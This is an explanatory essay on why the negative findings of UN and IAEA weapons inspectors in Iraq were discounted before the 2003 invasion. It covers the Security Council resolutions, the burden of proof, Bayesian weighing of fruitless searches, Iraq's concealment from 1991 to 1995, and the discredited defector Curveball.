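# Why the negative findings of weapons inspectors in Iraq were not believed, 2002–2003

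## What the inspectors in Iraq had to establish

From 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003, inspectors from two international bodies searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and for long-range missiles. They found one type of missile that flew further than the rules allowed, but no stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had restarted its old weapons programmes. The American and British governments still believed Iraq had the weapons and invaded on 19 March. No stockpiles turned up after the invasion either, only occasional chemical munitions left over from before 1991. Charles Duelfer, who by 2004 led the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, testified that the stocks "do not exist", according to the Arms Control Association.

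A negative finding is a report that someone searched for a banned thing and did not find it. How much it should change people's minds depends on how good the search was and what they believed beforehand. In Iraq it also depended on the rules, because the Security Council had done more than send inspectors to look for weapons.

### The three resolutions

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove its army out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, passed on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to accept, unconditionally and under international supervision, the destruction or removal of all its chemical and biological weapons, the agents that fill them, the plants and laboratories used to develop and make them, and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The resolution also barred Iraq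 from having nuclear weapons, the material for them or the means of making either. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the location, amount and type of all these items. It also had to promise never to rebuild them and accept continuing monitoring.

To press Iraq to comply, the Council kept a ban on its exports that would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed all of these actions. Any permanent member could block that agreement, so the ban would not end merely because inspectors had nothing left to find. Few people expected this to matter for long. The resolution set deadlines in days, and Jacques Baute, who directed the nuclear inspectors' Iraq office, recalled in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) a general expectation that the work would take a few months at most. Inspections in fact lasted until December 1998, when the inspectors left ahead of American and British air strikes. Iraq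 then kept them out for nearly four years.

On 17 December 1999 the Council offered Iraq easier terms in resolution 1284. If Iraq cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days after a reinforced monitoring system was fully running, the Council intended to suspend the civilian sanctions for 120 days at a time. An adverse report from either chief inspector would end the suspension on the fifth working day, unless the Council decided otherwise. The inspectors were to list the "key remaining disarmament tasks", and Iraq was to be told precisely what each task required. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) contains the text and the speeches.

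Eleven Council members voted for Resolution 1284 and none against, but China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, mostly complaining that it was vague. China's ambassador asked why Iraq would comply if it could see no light at the end of the tunnel. In its introduction to the text, published as *UN Resolution 1284*, the Arms Control Association noted that the Council had left both "key remaining disarmament tasks" and "cooperated in all respects" to be defined later. Iraq refused the resolution's terms until September 2002. The list of tasks was still being prepared in January 2003, less than two months before the war.

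Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, was much harsher. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) gives the full text. The Council declared Iraq already in "material breach", a term from treaty law for a violation so serious that the other side may suspend its own obligations, and offered it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had thirty days to produce a complete declaration of its programmes. Inspectors gained the right to enter any site without notice, including presidential palaces, to freeze all movement around it, and to interview anyone in private, abroad if the inspectors chose. They were to start within 45 days and report 60 days later.

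The Council defined a further breach as false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" failure to comply and cooperate fully. The UN's own summary treated a false statement or omission as enough by itself, though the "and" left room to argue that a breach needed both. On either reading, Iraq could commit a further breach without possessing any banned weapons.

### The inspecting bodies

The Council split the work by type of weapon. It assigned nuclear matters to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA already inspected civil nuclear sites. For chemical and biological weapons and missiles, the Council created a special commission, UNSCOM. The two bodies' roles overlapped a little because UNSCOM could name extra sites for the nuclear inspectors to visit and had to give the IAEA "assistance and cooperation",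 a phrase Baute calls vague at best.

Security Council Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and left the IAEA's role unchanged. China's ambassador had accused UNSCOM of misleading the Council and acting without the Council's authority. UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's archives and duties, but its staff were to be international civil servants working to a plan that the Council approved. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had earlier run the IAEA, became head of UNMOVIC. Mohamed ElBaradei now ran the IAEA.

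ElBaradei began with a baseline that Blix lacked. In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, his statement of 27 January 2003, ElBaradei said that when inspections stopped in 1998, the IAEA was confident that it had missed no significant part of the nuclear programme and saw no indication that Iraq could still physically make weapons-grade material. The agency did not claim absolute certainty, and it could conclude nothing about the years since. Blix inherited two lists of open questions from early 1999, one from UNSCOM and one from a panel under Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, who sent it to the Council with his *Letter dated 27 March 1999*. According to Blix, the two documents neither contended that weapons remained nor ruled it out.

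UNMOVIC and the IAEA were to report facts, and the Security Council was to decide what followed from them. When the Council voted on Resolution 1441, the French, Chinese and Russian representatives took the text to mean that war would not follow automatically. The American representative said that nothing in it stopped a state from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions.

### The burden of proof

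The burden was on Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, so the inspectors did not have to prove that it still had weapons. Blix (2003), in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* of 9 January, contrasted this with a criminal trial. A court may acquit a person accused of illegally possessing weapons for lack of evidence, but a state that has used such weapons and wants the world's confidence must present solid evidence that they are gone, or hand over what is left. He said this evidence might include budgets, letters of credit, records of production, destruction and transport, and interviews with people who had not been intimidated. Without such evidence, the inspectors could not close a file and would have to record that the absence of the item was "not assured".

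The case for this rule is that only Iraq could know. A government runs weapons programmes through ministries and payrolls, which leave records and witnesses. Iraq had also already denied having a biological weapons programme that UNSCOM uncovered in 1995. In *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, Blix (2003) contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to give up its nuclear weapons and welcomed inspectors so that it would be believed.

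Iraq claimed that in the summer of 1991 it had destroyed much of its arsenal without inspectors present, along with the records of its biological programme. If that was true, it had also destroyed the best proof of its own compliance, so a shortage of records could not show whether it was lying. In his briefing of 14 February, *Report by Hans Blix*, Blix acknowledged that producing the evidence might not always be easy for Iraq, but said that "it is not the task of the inspectors to find it". He also thought that Iraq had not really tried. It had offered the names of some 400 people from its past programmes, when UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500. The Arms Control Association likewise concluded, in *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, that Iraq's declarations never adequately accounted for its programmes or proved that the weapons were gone.

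Governments had disagreed about the burden of proof since at least 1999. When the Council adopted resolution 1284, Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, protested that nobody had shown it concrete proof of an Iraqi threat. The American representative replied that Iraq's record of "cheat and retreat" meant it did not deserve the benefit of the doubt. The Amorim panel had taken the more practical view that some uncertainty was inevitable and that how much to tolerate was a policy judgement.

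A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence runs out, not how likely the accusation is to be true. The two are easily confused, but everyone in these exchanges could have kept them apart. Iraq could fail to meet its burden, and deserve to fail, even if it probably had no banned weapons. Blix was careful about this distinction. In January he refused to presume either that Iraq had banned items or that it had none. In June, after the war, he warned in his *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) against concluding "that something exists just because it is unaccounted for".

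Inspectors used "unaccounted for" as a technical term. They drew up a material balance, an account of what Iraq had made or imported less what it had used or destroyed. If the records show a hundred shells made and ninety fired or scrapped, ten are unaccounted for. Those ten may be in a bunker, but they may also be a clerk's mistake, or shells that somebody blew up in the desert without writing it down.

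### Three questions

"Does Iraq have weapons of mass destruction?" ran together at least three questions, and the evidence for each was different.

One question for the inspectors was whether stocks from before 1991 had survived. A search of a country the size of Iraq could easily miss shells and drums of agent, which need no staff or electricity in storage. Much of the argument therefore depended on the material balance, which compared what Iraq had made or imported with what had been used or destroyed. The nuclear accounts were in far better order than those for Iraq's other weapons programmes. The IAEA had removed Iraq's weapons-usable material by early 1994, and ElBaradei did not regard the few remaining questions about the old programme as unresolved disarmament issues.

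The inspectors also had to establish whether Iraq had restarted its programmes after they left in 1998. The IAEA (2003) told the Council in April 2003 that this had become the key issue for its own work. Production is harder to hide than storage, since it needs buildings, specialists and imported machinery. Nuclear work can also leave radioactive traces in water and on surfaces, and the agency's inspectors took samples of both. Biological production was harder to detect because it might fit into a few vehicles. Blix warned the Council in January that banned activity could be going on underground or in mobile units.

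The inspectors also had to establish whether Iraq was cooperating, which they could observe directly, for example by whether they were let into a site. Blix divided cooperation into process, which was mainly access, and substance, which meant evidence and explanations. In late January he rated Iraq fairly well on process and poorly on substance. ElBaradei similarly distinguished passive from proactive support. Twenty years later, Robert Kelley, a senior member of the IAEA team, judged the Iraqis more generously. In *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors ...*, he called their attitude highly cooperative, though his evidence comes mostly from the nuclear side, where Iraq had the least left to explain.

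Whether Iraq was cooperating and whether it had weapons were separate questions. Iraq might withhold documents out of pride, fear or disorder and have no weapons. It might also let inspectors into every site they asked to see because the weapons were somewhere else. Poor cooperation was some evidence of hidden weapons, but under resolution 1441 it was also a breach in itself, and a government could move from "Iraq is in breach" to "Iraq is armed" without noticing that these were different claims.

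### Weighing a search that finds nothing

The example of a lost passport shows how much a search that finds nothing should count as evidence. A woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her passport is in the desk. This is the prior, the probability before the new evidence. She searches the desk and does not find it. Her search would find the passport three times in four if it were there, so its detection probability is 0.75.

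The next step is to ask how probable that result was on each hypothesis. If the passport is in the desk, a search like hers fails one time in four. If it is elsewhere, the search is certain to fail, assuming that she never mistakes some other booklet for her passport. The ratio of the two, 0.25 to 1, is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable (here, less probable) the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To use it, turn the prior into odds, the chance for divided by the chance against, and multiply:

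**odds after = odds before × (1 − detection probability)**

Her odds were 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying them by 0.25 gives 1, an even chance, so her new probability, called the posterior, is 50 per cent. Counting people gives the same answer. Of a hundred people in her position, eighty have the passport in the desk, and sixty of those find it. Of the forty who don't find it, twenty still have it in the desk.

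Her husband thought the desk unlikely and put its probability at 20 per cent. The same failed search lowers his odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6 per cent. The search has cut both their odds by a factor of four, and they still disagree, though neither has made a mistake. If she had just glanced into the top drawer, with a detection probability of 0.1, her 80 per cent would have fallen only to 78.

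A second search of the same quality would cut the odds by a factor of four again, but only if its chance of missing the passport is independent of the first search's. If the passport has slipped behind a drawer that she never pulls out, looking twice is little better than looking once.

Because the multiplier can never exceed 1, a search that finds nothing cannot make the passport more likely to be in the desk. A doubter can at most set the detection probability at zero, which leaves the odds unchanged. When Blix told the Council in January that the absence of a "smoking gun" was "no guarantee", he was pointing out that the detection probability was below 1, which is true of nearly every search. The search could still carry information, depending on how far below 1 the probability was, and that figure could be very different for a barrel buried in 1991 and a working uranium plant.

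## 1991 to 1998: hidden programmes come to light

Before the 1991 war the IAEA checked Iraq's nuclear material twice a year and raised no alarm. Its inspectors confirmed that two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad held the material Iraq had declared. These buildings made up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the agency had no hard information.

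The checks could show whether declared uranium had gone missing, but they had almost no chance of finding a secret plant because nobody was looking for one. Even ten years of clean results were therefore no reason to think that Iraq had no secret plants.

Even for declared uranium, an inspection could show only that the material was in place on the day of the visit. Iraq's reactor fuel included highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb. Inspectors carried out a routine check of this material in November 1990, three months after the invasion of Kuwait. Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert all of it after the check, enrich part of it further and turn it into metal for a bomb by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The work would have taken about five months, and inspectors came every six months.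 War broke out in January 1991, and the IAEA later concluded that Iraq had not diverted any of the fuel.

### The uranium programme

The first IAEA team to work under Resolution 687 reached Iraq on 14 May 1991. Bombing had wrecked Tuwaitha. Iraqi staff helped the team measure the declared fuel and readily showed them the pits in farmland where they had buried some of it during the air raids. Elsewhere on the site, somebody had stripped the buildings, knocked some of them down further after the bombing and scattered rubble from other places over the remains. The team also visited Tarmiya, which Iraq said had made electrical transformers, but its enormous power supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets did not fit a transformer factory. The inspectors located the declared uranium but left without proof of a secret programme.

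Reconnaissance photographs then showed that Iraqis had dug up large buried discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had gone. The Americans also learned that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that use a magnetic field to separate the lighter uranium atoms needed for a bomb from the heavier ones. Green Left's *Does Iraq have the bomb?* credits a defector with this information. Thorne, who served on the IAEA's team, mentions no defector and writes only that the information surfaced at about this time. Veterans of the American wartime calutron project studied the first team's photographs of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets.

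The second team looked for the magnets. Guards kept it out of a military camp for three days, and by the time it got in, the equipment was gone. Three days later the inspectors arrived without notice at another camp, and guards again refused them entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, some of it uncovered.

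On 7 July, facing a Security Council deadline, Iraq declared three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It still denied working on a bomb. In September another team, acting on intelligence, entered two buildings in central Baghdad and seized a large quantity of documents. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for days, demanding the documents back. They included a progress report on an implosion weapon, which uses explosives to crush a core of uranium. Payrolls and organisation charts showed a large, well-funded programme. In October Iraq admitted to weapons research.

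Before the 1991 war the IAEA had known of one nuclear centre in Iraq. Thorne's lists from early 1992 include nineteen different sites. Some of these had never been secret. The phosphate plant at Al Qaim did make fertiliser, and Iraq had hidden only the uranium it also produced. Even these lists omit Rashdiyah, where Iraq had developed its centrifuges for enriching uranium. Iraq was still refusing to acknowledge that site in 1995.

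Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the calutron plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from enough material for a bomb, and that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. David Kay had led the second inspection team. The IAEA and the intelligence agencies had missed a programme of that size, so it was reasonable afterwards to think that Iraq would lie about weapons and could hide a great deal.

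The same events showed that better methods worked. The first team arrived less than eight weeks before the declaration of 7 July. In that time the inspectors combined visits to undeclared sites, overhead photographs and inside information, none of which had been part of the routine checks. Applying the pre-war detection probability to the inspections after 1991 would therefore underrate them, at least for an industrial plant with its own power supply. Tips could also be wrong. In February 1992 inspectors visited a site said to hold an underground plutonium reactor and found no evidence of nuclear work.

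### The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret

In April 1991 Iraq also left undeclared two-thirds of its operational long-range missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Iraqi officials later said they had kept the weapons for about two months because they thought the country's existence was at stake.

Iraq then switched from hiding weapons to destroying them. By its account, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had taken charge of the military industries in 1987, gave the order in early July 1991, within days of the magnet chase. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) gives Iraq's official reason, that the items would otherwise "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM". Iraq destroyed them without the supervision that Resolution 687 required, did not tell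 UNSCOM until March 1992, and later said that most of the records had been destroyed too.

The damage to the evidence depended on what Iraq had destroyed. Missile engines are large pieces of metal with serial numbers, so when inspectors dug up the remains in 1996 and 1997, they could identify engines from 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret.

Liquids were harder to account for. In 1996 Iraq pointed out the place at al-Hakam, its main biological weapons factory, where it said it had dumped its anthrax. UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) reports that samples contained raised levels of anthrax spores. This fitted Iraq's story, but nobody could work out from the samples how many litres had gone into the ground. The same problem arose with VX, a nerve agent. UNMOVIC (2005) concluded that the secret destruction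 had removed physical evidence essential for complete verification and left serious uncertainty about how much VX Iraq had made and what had happened to it.

Inspectors would have found spores in the soil, no records and no reliable total whether Iraq had poured away all its anthrax or poured away nine-tenths and hidden the rest. Because this evidence was about equally likely in either case, it did little to show which had happened, and more samples from the same pit would not have helped. Even an honest Iraqi government would have had no better evidence to show in 2002. SIPRI (2023) published six lessons for future disarmament from Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, and the first is not to destroy evidence before anyone can analyse it thoroughly.

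Iraq also attached false details to claims that were largely true. It told UNSCOM that several imported missile launchers had been lost in the war with Iran, then that it had destroyed them itself in the summer of 1991, and finally, after inspectors had disproved the second version, that it had destroyed five of them in October 1991. Remains of all ten imported combat launchers did turn up. But the changing dates implied that Iraq had kept hiding some of them for months after it had supposedly destroyed them, and it refused to explain why. UNSCOM found physical evidence of a similar delay in destroying some biological warheads. The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), the closest thing to a final account from UNSCOM, describes both cases.

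### Anthrax, yeast and Hussein Kamel

Iraq's biological weapons programme stayed hidden for four years, although inspectors had been inside its main factory, al-Hakam, in 1991. Iraq had built al-Hakam in 1988 to make biological weapons. By the time UNSCOM first saw it, the staff had removed the obvious signs of this and were making, or trying to make, yeast for animal feed with the equipment. The inspectors noted that some of the sites they visited could serve civilian or weapons purposes, but they found no conclusive evidence of weapons work. Al-Hakam continued to operate and expand until 1995. UNSCOM also followed up outside reports of suspect sites, some supposedly with underground structures, and found none that matched the descriptions.

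Inspectors who visited al-Hakam found no evidence of a weapons programme, although it was a biological weapons plant. Fermenters that grow yeast can also grow anthrax, and staff with a few weeks' warning can remove other evidence. The chance that a site visit would expose a biological weapons plant was therefore low, and far lower than for a hall full of calutrons.

UNSCOM finally made its case about Iraq's biological programme through purchasing records. Foreign suppliers told it that Iraq had bought particular kinds of equipment and large quantities of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Iraq could not show a legitimate use for them. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the material to make biological agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced such agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons.

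In early August 1995 Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and blamed him for the concealment. On 20 August Iraqi officials took UNSCOM to a farm said to belong to his family and showed it more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents on every category of weapon. Iraq also dropped an ultimatum to UNSCOM with a 31 August deadline, as MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995) reported.

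Iraq admitted to producing biological agents more than a month before Kamel defected, although he is often credited with exposing the programme. His defection led to the disclosure of the filled weapons and the farm archive, and it embarrassed the inspectors. UNSCOM conceded in the United Nations letter that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and that it had to revise favourable conclusions based mostly on accepting Iraq's declarations at face value. From then on it asked for documents and physical evidence and investigated Iraq's concealment. It also judged that the archive was only a selection and that Iraq still held the rest.

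Kamel met the inspectors in Amman for about three hours on the evening of 22 August. UNSCOM recorded the interview in a *Note for the File* marked "sensitive". He said that Iraq had kept blueprints, moulds for making missiles, computer disks on the nuclear programme and two Russian launchers, which Special Guards units were moving about. He called keeping the launchers a first step back to production. He also said that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons, and added: "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed."

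American leaders later used only the first half of this testimony. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed* recounts that President Bush invoked Kamel in a televised address on 7 October 2002, as did Colin Powell, his secretary of state, before the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Kamel was then best known for exposing Iraq's deceptions about its biological weapons. According to FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*, *Newsweek* made public his claim that the stocks were gone in its issue dated 3 March 2003. Kamel could not be asked about it because he had been killed soon after returning to Iraq in 1996.

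Hussein Kamel's testimony was not conclusive. He was vague about dates, placing the destruction of biological weapons sometimes before the inspectors' first visits and sometimes after. He denied that Iraq had run a crash programme to turn its reactor fuel into a bomb, although the IAEA accepted that it had. He might have wanted credit for disarming Iraq, and he could not know what happened after he left. But he had run the weapons industries, had just declared that he would work against the regime, and volunteered other things that it was hiding, so he had little reason to clear Saddam Hussein of the main charge. The engines that inspectors later dug up also bore out his claim about the missiles.

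In the interview, Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's Iraq team, also showed Kamel a document that had arrived by fax that April, apparently a letter to Kamel about the nuclear programme. Both men judged it a forgery. Inspectors were therefore already receiving false evidence about Iraq's weapons from outside the country in 1995, when Iraq was still hiding real evidence.

Philip Bobbitt, a former director for intelligence programmes at the US National Security Council, argued in Dawn's *How proof became a burden* (2004) that 1995 did lasting damage. He wrote that Iraq had fooled the intelligence agencies twice, in 1991 and 1995, and that they responded by asking for proof that programmes had ended permanently, where they had once asked for proof that programmes existed. His account of the shift is plausible, but his claim that UN inspectors had been only weeks away from giving Iraq a clean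 bill of health is hard to reconcile with UNSCOM's warning to the Council in April 1995. The agencies also had less reason than he implies to treat the second surprise like the first. By 1995 the inspectors had worked out for themselves that Iraq had a secret biological programme, although Kamel's defection showed how much they had missed about its extent.

### What the accounts could not explain

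After 1995 much of UNSCOM's work went into material balances, including one for imported missiles. Iraq said it had bought 819, of which it had spent 8 before 1980, fired 516 in the war with Iran, used 69 in tests and fired 93 in 1991. UNSCOM watched the destruction of 48 more, and Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the remaining 85. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they could account for 817 of the 819. The method worked for these missiles because the supplier had provided delivery data and serial numbers, so the total did not depend on Iraq's word.

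Anthrax was a different matter. The first step was to work out how much growth medium was missing:

**medium unaccounted for = imported − destroyed − used − lost or spoiled**

The second was to multiply the remainder by the number of litres of anthrax that a kilogram of medium can yield.

Suppliers provided information on the imports of growth medium, and inspectors had supervised the destruction. The figures for use and loss came from Iraq, which said that it had no complete records. UNSCOM thought this basis so poor that it declined to present a material balance for the biological programme. American officials nevertheless cited a remainder of at least 2,160 kilograms of medium as UNSCOM's finding. According to a summary by the Project on Defense Alternatives, inspectors had destroyed 17,750 kilograms, about eight times as much. If Iraq had overstated its purchases or forgotten a few spoiled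 consignments, those errors could account for the whole remainder without any hidden medium. If it had understated its purchases, the true remainder would be larger.

Estimating anthrax stocks from the missing growth medium required further assumptions. In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the medium missing from Iraq's latest declaration would be enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*. For that much to exist, Iraq would have needed to keep the medium, successfully grow anthrax in it and store the product in secret. Blix also saw strong indications that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had kept some after the supposed date of destruction. But he said only that it "might still exist", and the 5,000 litres was an estimate of what Iraq could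 have made.

The clearest error in the inputs concerned chemical bombs. In July 1998 an inspector found a document listing the munitions that Iraq had used in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and handed it over only after inspections resumed in November 2002. According to the document, Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. Fewer bombs dropped meant more left over, so UNSCOM said that the document invalidated the starting point of its accounts for 1991. According to *Unravelling the Known Unknowns* (Isenberg and Davis, 2004), Iraq made over 200,000 chemical munitions in the 1980s, so the discrepancy was about 3 per cent of the total. The discrepancy would be the same if Iraq was hiding 6,000 bombs, if it had guessed at its wartime use when it wrote the declaration, or if the document left out some of the bombs dropped.

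The balances also did not allow for the decay of chemical agents with age. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that UNSCOM had found as early as 1991 that the large quantities of nerve agent in Iraq's stores had lost most of their lethality. A missing tonne of that agent, even if it existed, was probably harmless by 2002. Mustard gas lasted longer. Iraq said that it had lost 550 mustard shells after the 1991 war and that their contents would have decayed long ago, but when UNSCOM tested mustard from a dozen similar shells in 1998, it was still 94 to 97 per cent pure.

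### The end of inspections

By the summer of 1998 Iraq and UNSCOM no longer agreed on who had to prove what. Iraq insisted that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or certify that it had none. UNSCOM replied that reversing the burden of proof would invite serious error. On 3 August Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, asked Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, for the 1991 directive on which weapons to destroy and which to keep, and for the reports on how officials had carried it out (transcript, *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*). These papers might have shown whether Iraq had destroyed all of the weapons or only some, which the soil samples could not. Iraq said that such documents no longer existed or could not be found, but it had said the same before about documents that later turned up.

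The inspectors left in December 1998. By then they had overseen the destruction of more than 38,500 filled and empty chemical munitions, 760 tons of chemical agent and over 3,300 tons of the ingredients for making more, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives. They had demolished al-Hakam in 1996. The IAEA had reported in 1997 that it had a coherent picture of the nuclear programme, and in 1999 the Amorim panel judged that inspectors had eliminated "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes, as the Arms Control Association notes. But UNSCOM had not been able to verify Iraq's claim that nothing remained.

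The inspectors' departure also ended the monitoring of factories and machinery that could have shown whether Iraq was starting again. The IAEA in Vienna kept studying satellite images, but its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* told the Council that this was no substitute for inspectors on the ground.

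## 1998 to 2002: defectors and estimates while no inspectors were in Iraq

After the inspectors left, American intelligence officers often had to work from a distance, because the United States had no embassy in Baghdad. The agencies still had satellite photographs, reports of what Iraq was trying to buy, and the stories of Iraqis who had left, but intercepted communications helped little. The fullest public account of this evidence is the Iraq case study in the *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission that read the agencies' own files.

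For most of this period, US intelligence agencies admitted that they knew little about Iraq's weapons programmes. In 1999 they told Congress that they had no direct evidence that Iraq had restarted the programmes, but that its past behaviour made this likely, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *WMD in Iraq*. They repeated this almost word for word in later reports. In December 2000 they judged that Iraq had still not taken major steps to revive its nuclear programme, and through 2001 they saw no evidence of large-scale production of chemical weapons.

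This was a fair position. Iraq had hidden weapons before, so there was already good reason to think it was hiding them again. Satellites would probably have missed a small biological plant, so their failure to find one was only weak evidence that none existed. By October 2002 the agencies had gone much further and judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A defector's story did most to change their minds about the biological programme, photographs of lorries about the chemical one, and an order for aluminium tubes about the nuclear one.

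### Curveball

The defector was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. American officials code-named him Curveball. He said that Iraq had begun a secret programme in 1995 to make biological weapons in mobile laboratories, to hide them from inspectors. He also said that one unit had started production as early as 1997, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed twelve workers.

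His story explained why inspectors had not found the laboratories. If the laboratories were on trailers, searches of fixed sites had almost no chance of detecting them, so years of finding nothing were only weak evidence that they did not exist. The story could still have been true, but the case for the laboratories depended on whether he was telling the truth.

American analysts could not question the defector known as Curveball, because his handlers said he would refuse to speak to Americans. The handlers were German intelligence officers, though the WMD Commission refers to them only as a foreign liaison service. They questioned him themselves and passed the results to the human intelligence service of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. DIA officials saw their service as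 a "conduit" and did not try to check who he was or what he could have known. They thought analysts should decide whether to believe him, though the analysts had only the reports to go on.

CIA analysts checked the story. His technical descriptions were detailed, and when American contractors tried the design, it worked. Satellite photographs confirmed that some of the buildings he described existed, and UNSCOM had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". These checks showed that the laboratories were possible and that he knew some of the places. But they did little to show whether he had seen a mobile laboratory, because an engineer who had worked in those buildings and read the open literature could have passed them without seeing one.

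There were also reasons to doubt him:

- In May 2000 an American official met him once, to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive. The official noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said that he spoke none, and that he seemed to have a hangover.
- In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him.
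- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that the trailers supposedly took at one site. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive American satellites.
- In April 2002 another service that received his reports wrote that much of what he said was probably true, but that some of his behaviour was "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators".

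Both foreign services continued to back Curveball's reports officially. The warning closest to the source came in late September or early October 2002, as the agencies were finishing their estimate. A CIA division chief asked a German representative over lunch whether Americans could meet Curveball. According to the division chief, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the German service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment.

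In December the CIA held a meeting about the dispute. One of the division chief's subordinates argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, that his information had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The deputy director's assistant, who had called the meeting, regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and wrote a summary that played down the doubts. The next day the Germans again refused access to Curveball but agreed that the Americans could use his information publicly. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany reported that nobody had been able to verify his information.

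The division chief said he then warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, who told the WMD Commission that he remembered no such conversation. The doubts did not reach Colin Powell, who used the story before the Security Council on 5 February 2003. After the invasion, American analysts learned that Curveball's office had dismissed him in 1995 and that he had been abroad when the supposed accident happened. When the CIA questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agencies withdrew all his reports. The CIA suspected that he had lied to win asylum.

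### Sources that seemed to agree

The agencies attributed their claims about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, and three other people one each. The first, another asylum seeker, retracted his claim in October 2003. The second described fermenters on trucks and railway wagons. The third came from the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group under Ahmad Chalabi that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

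The Washington representatives of the Iraqi National Congress introduced one defector to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and he said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. Officers questioned him in February 2002, and the CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon concluded that he was making things up. In May the DIA sent out a notice calling him a fabricator, but it neither withdrew his original report nor attached the notice to it. Analysts could connect the two only if they remembered the notice and recognised the report as his. By July they were using the report again, and it went into the October 2002 intelligence estimate and Powell's speech to the UN.

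The October estimate also cited a defector who described a possible new nuclear facility. The CIA later concluded that the INC was directing him. Readers might have taken his account and another Iraqi's description of biological laboratories as separate signs that Iraq was rearming, but both sources had come through the INC, an exile group with an interest in that conclusion.

Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence if they share an origin. Suppose a defector is four times as likely to describe mobile laboratories if they exist as if they do not. Three unconnected defectors would multiply the odds that the laboratories exist by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If one defector had coached the other two, the three accounts would multiply the odds by only 4, because the coached accounts would add nothing. For the same reason, a hundred reports from Curveball were little stronger evidence than one.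 The agreement of several foreign services about him also added little, since they were all judging the same man's story.

The CIA found no evidence that the INC had any connection with Curveball, and it judged that the two INC sources had a "negligible" effect on the agencies' overall conclusions. Curveball's story had a wider effect, because it also supported the judgment about chemical weapons, which he had not described. One CIA analyst said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons was built on the confidence about biological ones. Analysts thought that if Iraq had a hidden biological programme, it was probably hiding a chemical one too.

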